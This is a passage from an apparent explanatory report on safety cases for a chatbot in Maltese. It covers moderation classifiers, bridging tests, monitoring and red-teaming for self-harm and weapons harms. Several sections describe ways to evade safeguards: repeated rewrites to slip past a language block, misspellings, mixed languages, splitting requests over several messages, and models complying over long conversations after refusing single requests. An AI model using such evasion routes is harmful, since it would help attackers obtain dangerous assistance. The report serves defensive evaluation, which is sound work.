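A multilingual classifier reads the original message, so it avoids translation errors and delays. Qwen3Guard's list of languages includes Maltese and PolyGuard's does not, but being listed doesn't show that a classifier works in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compared five open systems, including these two, with individual native speakers on hateful statements and harmless ones that use similar words. The system was reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More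 capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi.

The Arabic result is a concern for a developer that uses Arabic as its reference for Maltese, even though screening hateful statements is not these classifiers' main task.

The developer has to report both how often the system flags harmless messages and how often it misses harmful ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that if one counts only false alarms, the language a system understands worst can look the most fairly treated. A classifier that flags almost nothing in Maltese will rarely block a harmless message, but it will also miss nearly all the harmful ones.

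Training on local data can help considerably. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes LionGuard 2, a classifier built for Singapore with local categories of harm and examples of Singlish, Singapore's form of English. LionGuard 2 outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and crudely translated training data made it worse. SEALGuard, a classifier for Southeast Asian languages, did 48% better than the English-centred LlamaGuard at stopping harmful prompts, but its makers drew on 266,000 prompts. A developer would have to pay people to write such examples for Maltese.

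It can also run both kinds of classifier and block a message if either flags it. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 20% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4% and wrongly flag about 2%. If they miss the same messages, the second classifier adds false alarms without catching any more harmful messages.

### Restricting the service

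The developer could block Maltese. Software would identify the language of each message and reply to Maltese ones with a request to write in a supported language. There is little published evidence on how well such blocks work against people who try to get around them.

The software will make mistakes, especially with short or mixed messages. If it misses 2% of Maltese messages and an attacker rewrites a request ten times, the chance that at least one version gets through is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10), assuming independent errors. Mistakes also affect people who don't write Maltese. If the software wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of ten million English messages a day, it blocks 10,000. (These rates are invented.)

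A block denies Maltese speakers the whole service to prevent a small number of harmful answers. Many also speak English and could switch, but someone in distress may not. A narrower restriction would take less away from users. For example, the developer could limit detailed answers about dangerous biology to vetted users and leave the rest of the chatbot available in Maltese.

### A bridging test by native speakers

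A bridging test for Maltese would check whether the safeguards perform there as the other languages predict. Suppose the developer will accept an unsafe answer to at most 5% of messages and wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below that. It can choose among several sizes of test:

| Messages | Unsafe answers allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
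| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% |

All three tests protect equally well against a bad safeguard. A fairly good safeguard would fail the smallest test 70% of the time, so the developer has its own reason to test more messages. The largest test's sample size is close to the 300 or so patients needed, according to ICH's guideline, to assess serious side effects that occur in about 1% of patients.

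The developer shouldn't conclude that two languages have similar rates of unsafe answers just because their margins of error overlap. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1 of 30 messages in Arabic and 4 of 30 in Maltese, the margins overlap, but the true rate in Maltese could be several times higher. Smaller tests make overlap more likely. EMA's guideline likewise warns against inferring similarity from overlapping margins alone.

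Even a small test by a native speaker can reveal errors that software misses. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai took 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, in English and Farsi, and sent them to three models. A fluent Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues graded the answers, as did three guardrails (programs that check answers against a written policy). For the model Mistral Small, the average scores out of 5 were:

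| Grader | English answers | Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.10 | 3.55 |
| FlowJudge (average of two policy versions) | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The human grader considered the Farsi answers worse than the English ones, while FlowJudge rated them slightly better. When Mozilla.ai replaced the English policy given to another guardrail, Glider, with a Farsi translation, Glider's score for the same answer changed by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are rough because they come from one human grader and mostly single runs, but they are a good reason not to let software alone grade a bridging test.

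The burden on users is small, mainly a delay of days or weeks before the chatbot supports their language. A test like this could also serve as the safety floor that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for languages with little text.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch what the bridging test missed, provided it doesn't depend on the classifiers it is supposed to check. The developer can have Maltese speakers read a random sample of conversations. How much they find depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one message in 500 concerns self-harm and 5% of the answers to those are unsafe. A sample of 5,000 messages would contain about ten on self-harm, with a 40% chance of at least one unsafe answer. If only one message in 100,000 is a request for help with a weapon, the same sample has a 5% chance of containing even one. (The frequencies are invented.)

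Random monitoring is thus a useful check for self-harm after a few months but nearly worthless for weapons. It also means strangers read private conversations, so the developer should remove names and tell users about the monitoring. A button for reporting bad answers in Maltese is less intrusive, but few attackers will report that the chatbot helped them.

### The Maltese case for self-harm

The developer can now write its safety case for Maltese properly. It needs two separate arguments, because unsafe advice to someone at risk of self-harm mostly endangers that person, while help with a weapon endangers everyone. All the test results and limits in both arguments are invented. The first draft, on self-harm, relies on inference alone:

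| Part | Self-harm, first draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5% of messages from Maltese speakers at risk of self-harm get an unsafe answer. An answer is unsafe if it gives methods, overlooks a clear sign of risk or fails to mention help available in Malta. |
| Warrant | A model that understands Maltese about as well as Arabic will recognize the same signs of risk and respond in the same way. |
| Evidence | Unsafe answers: 2% in Arabic and at most 3% in each of the other six languages. Comprehension: 91% in Maltese, 94% in Arabic. |
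| Open defeaters | Maltese speakers may express distress in idioms that Arabic lacks. Many mix Maltese with English. Nobody has checked which helplines the model recommends. |
| Verdict | Not accepted |

The comprehension scores show a similarity, but nothing connects them to the way the model treats people in distress. The developer therefore runs a bridging test with 311 messages by Maltese speakers, some of whom work as crisis counsellors. They find eight unsafe answers, one fewer than the limit. Before accepting the claim, the developer separates the two kinds of message:

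| Messages | Number | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese only | 221 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Maltese mixed with English | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |
| All | 311 | 8 | 2.6% |

As with the pulse oximeter, the overall result hides a problem in the smaller group. The developer can be 95% sure that the rate for messages purely in Maltese is below about 2%, so it accepts the claim for those messages. It rejects the claim for mixed messages, where the observed rate is already above the limit.

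Results from other languages still matter because the bridging test covered only single messages, while the developer has tested thousands of long conversations in English. Since the model responded to the Maltese messages as predicted, the developer has some reason to expect the English results for long conversations to hold in Maltese too. But models that refuse single requests may comply over a conversation, so the developer records long conversations in Maltese as an open defeater and adds some to the next test.

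The developer needs a safeguard for mixed messages right away. It sets a classifier to react to the slightest sign of risk. When the classifier reacts, the user sees a short text with Maltese helplines, which a local counsellor has written and checked. A user who doesn't need the text loses only a few seconds, so the developer can tolerate many false alarms. Blocking mixed messages would be worse because it would turn away people who may need help.

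### The Maltese case for weapons

The weapons claim is that someone who writes in Maltese can't get more help with biological or chemical weapons than someone who writes in English. The developer rejects the inference from Arabic for the same reasons as before, but here a bridging test would not justify it either. A 5% pass mark is far too lenient for such a harm, and even 3,000 messages without a failure would be evidence only about typical messages, while an attacker looks for an unusual one that works.

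The developer therefore adds a topic filter that picks out every Maltese message that touches on biology or chemistry. Software translates these messages into English, and the model sees only the translation. Recognizing that a message is about bacteria is easier than recognizing a harmful intention, and a false alarm only makes the user's answer slower and stiffer, so the developer can make the filter very sensitive.

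| Part | Weapons, after the change |
|---|---|
| Claim | Writing in Maltese gives an attacker no more help than writing in English. |
| Warrant | The English safeguards check every Maltese message about biology or chemistry, and the model never reads the original. |
| Evidence | The filter caught all 600 test messages by Maltese speakers. A red team that included Maltese speakers got no further in 400 hours than another team did in English. The English safeguards have an accepted safety case. |
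| Open defeaters | Attackers may get past the filter with misspellings or mixed languages, or spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. |
| Verdict | Accepted until the next model release, with moderate confidence |

With 600 catches and no misses, the developer can be 95% sure that the filter misses fewer than one in 200 messages like those in the test. If the model complied with 10% of the harmful messages that slipped through, the overall rate of compliance would be at most 0.5% × 10%, or one in 2,000, for people who don't know which messages slip through. An attacker who finds a misspelling that the filter misses can use it every time and faces only the model's own refusals, which failed 10% of the time. The red team's result is therefore more important than the result on the 600 messages.

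Confidence in the verdict is only moderate because attackers will have far more than 400 hours after release. ECHA's assessors also grade their conclusions by confidence, which is more informative than a yes or no. If the red team had found one reliable way past the filter, the developer would have had to reject the claim and either repair the filter or restrict detailed answers on these subjects to vetted users.

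The same translation step would make the self-harm case worse, because it could erase the idioms that reveal distress. The filter therefore leaves other messages in Maltese. Any message that mentions both chemicals and suicide also goes to the self-harm safeguards.

### What changes the verdicts and triggers a retest

The two claims respond differently to the same news:

| New evidence | Self-harm | Weapons |
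|---|---|---|
| The safeguards pass in ten more languages | No change | No change |
| A user gets one confirmed unsafe answer in Maltese | Claim stands, since it allows up to 5%, but the developer looks for a pattern | Claim suspended if the same request fails in English |
| After a repair, 124 new mixed messages produce at most two unsafe answers | Claim extended to mixed messages | No change |
| The developer removes the translation step to make the chatbot faster | No change | Claim withdrawn |

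Testing ten more languages, such as Finnish or Thai, would not address the remaining doubts, which concern Maltese idioms, messages that mix languages, and ways to get past the filter.

Some events, such as a switch to a new model or additional training, should trigger a retest even if no one has reported a failure. This applies even when the training seems harmless. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which training a model on benign data in new languages weakened its safeguards. Training a chatbot to improve its Maltese could therefore make it less safe in that language.

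For self-harm, the developer should also retest if the share of mixed messages rises sharply or if its random samples contain more unsafe answers than the bridging test predicted. It should check the helpline numbers every few months. For weapons, it should repeat the red-team exercise whenever it replaces the topic filter or the translation software, and whenever someone publishes a new way of disguising text. The weapons claim should also expire on a fixed date, such as six months after release, unless a new red team has tried to break it, because random monitoring will almost never catch a weapons request.
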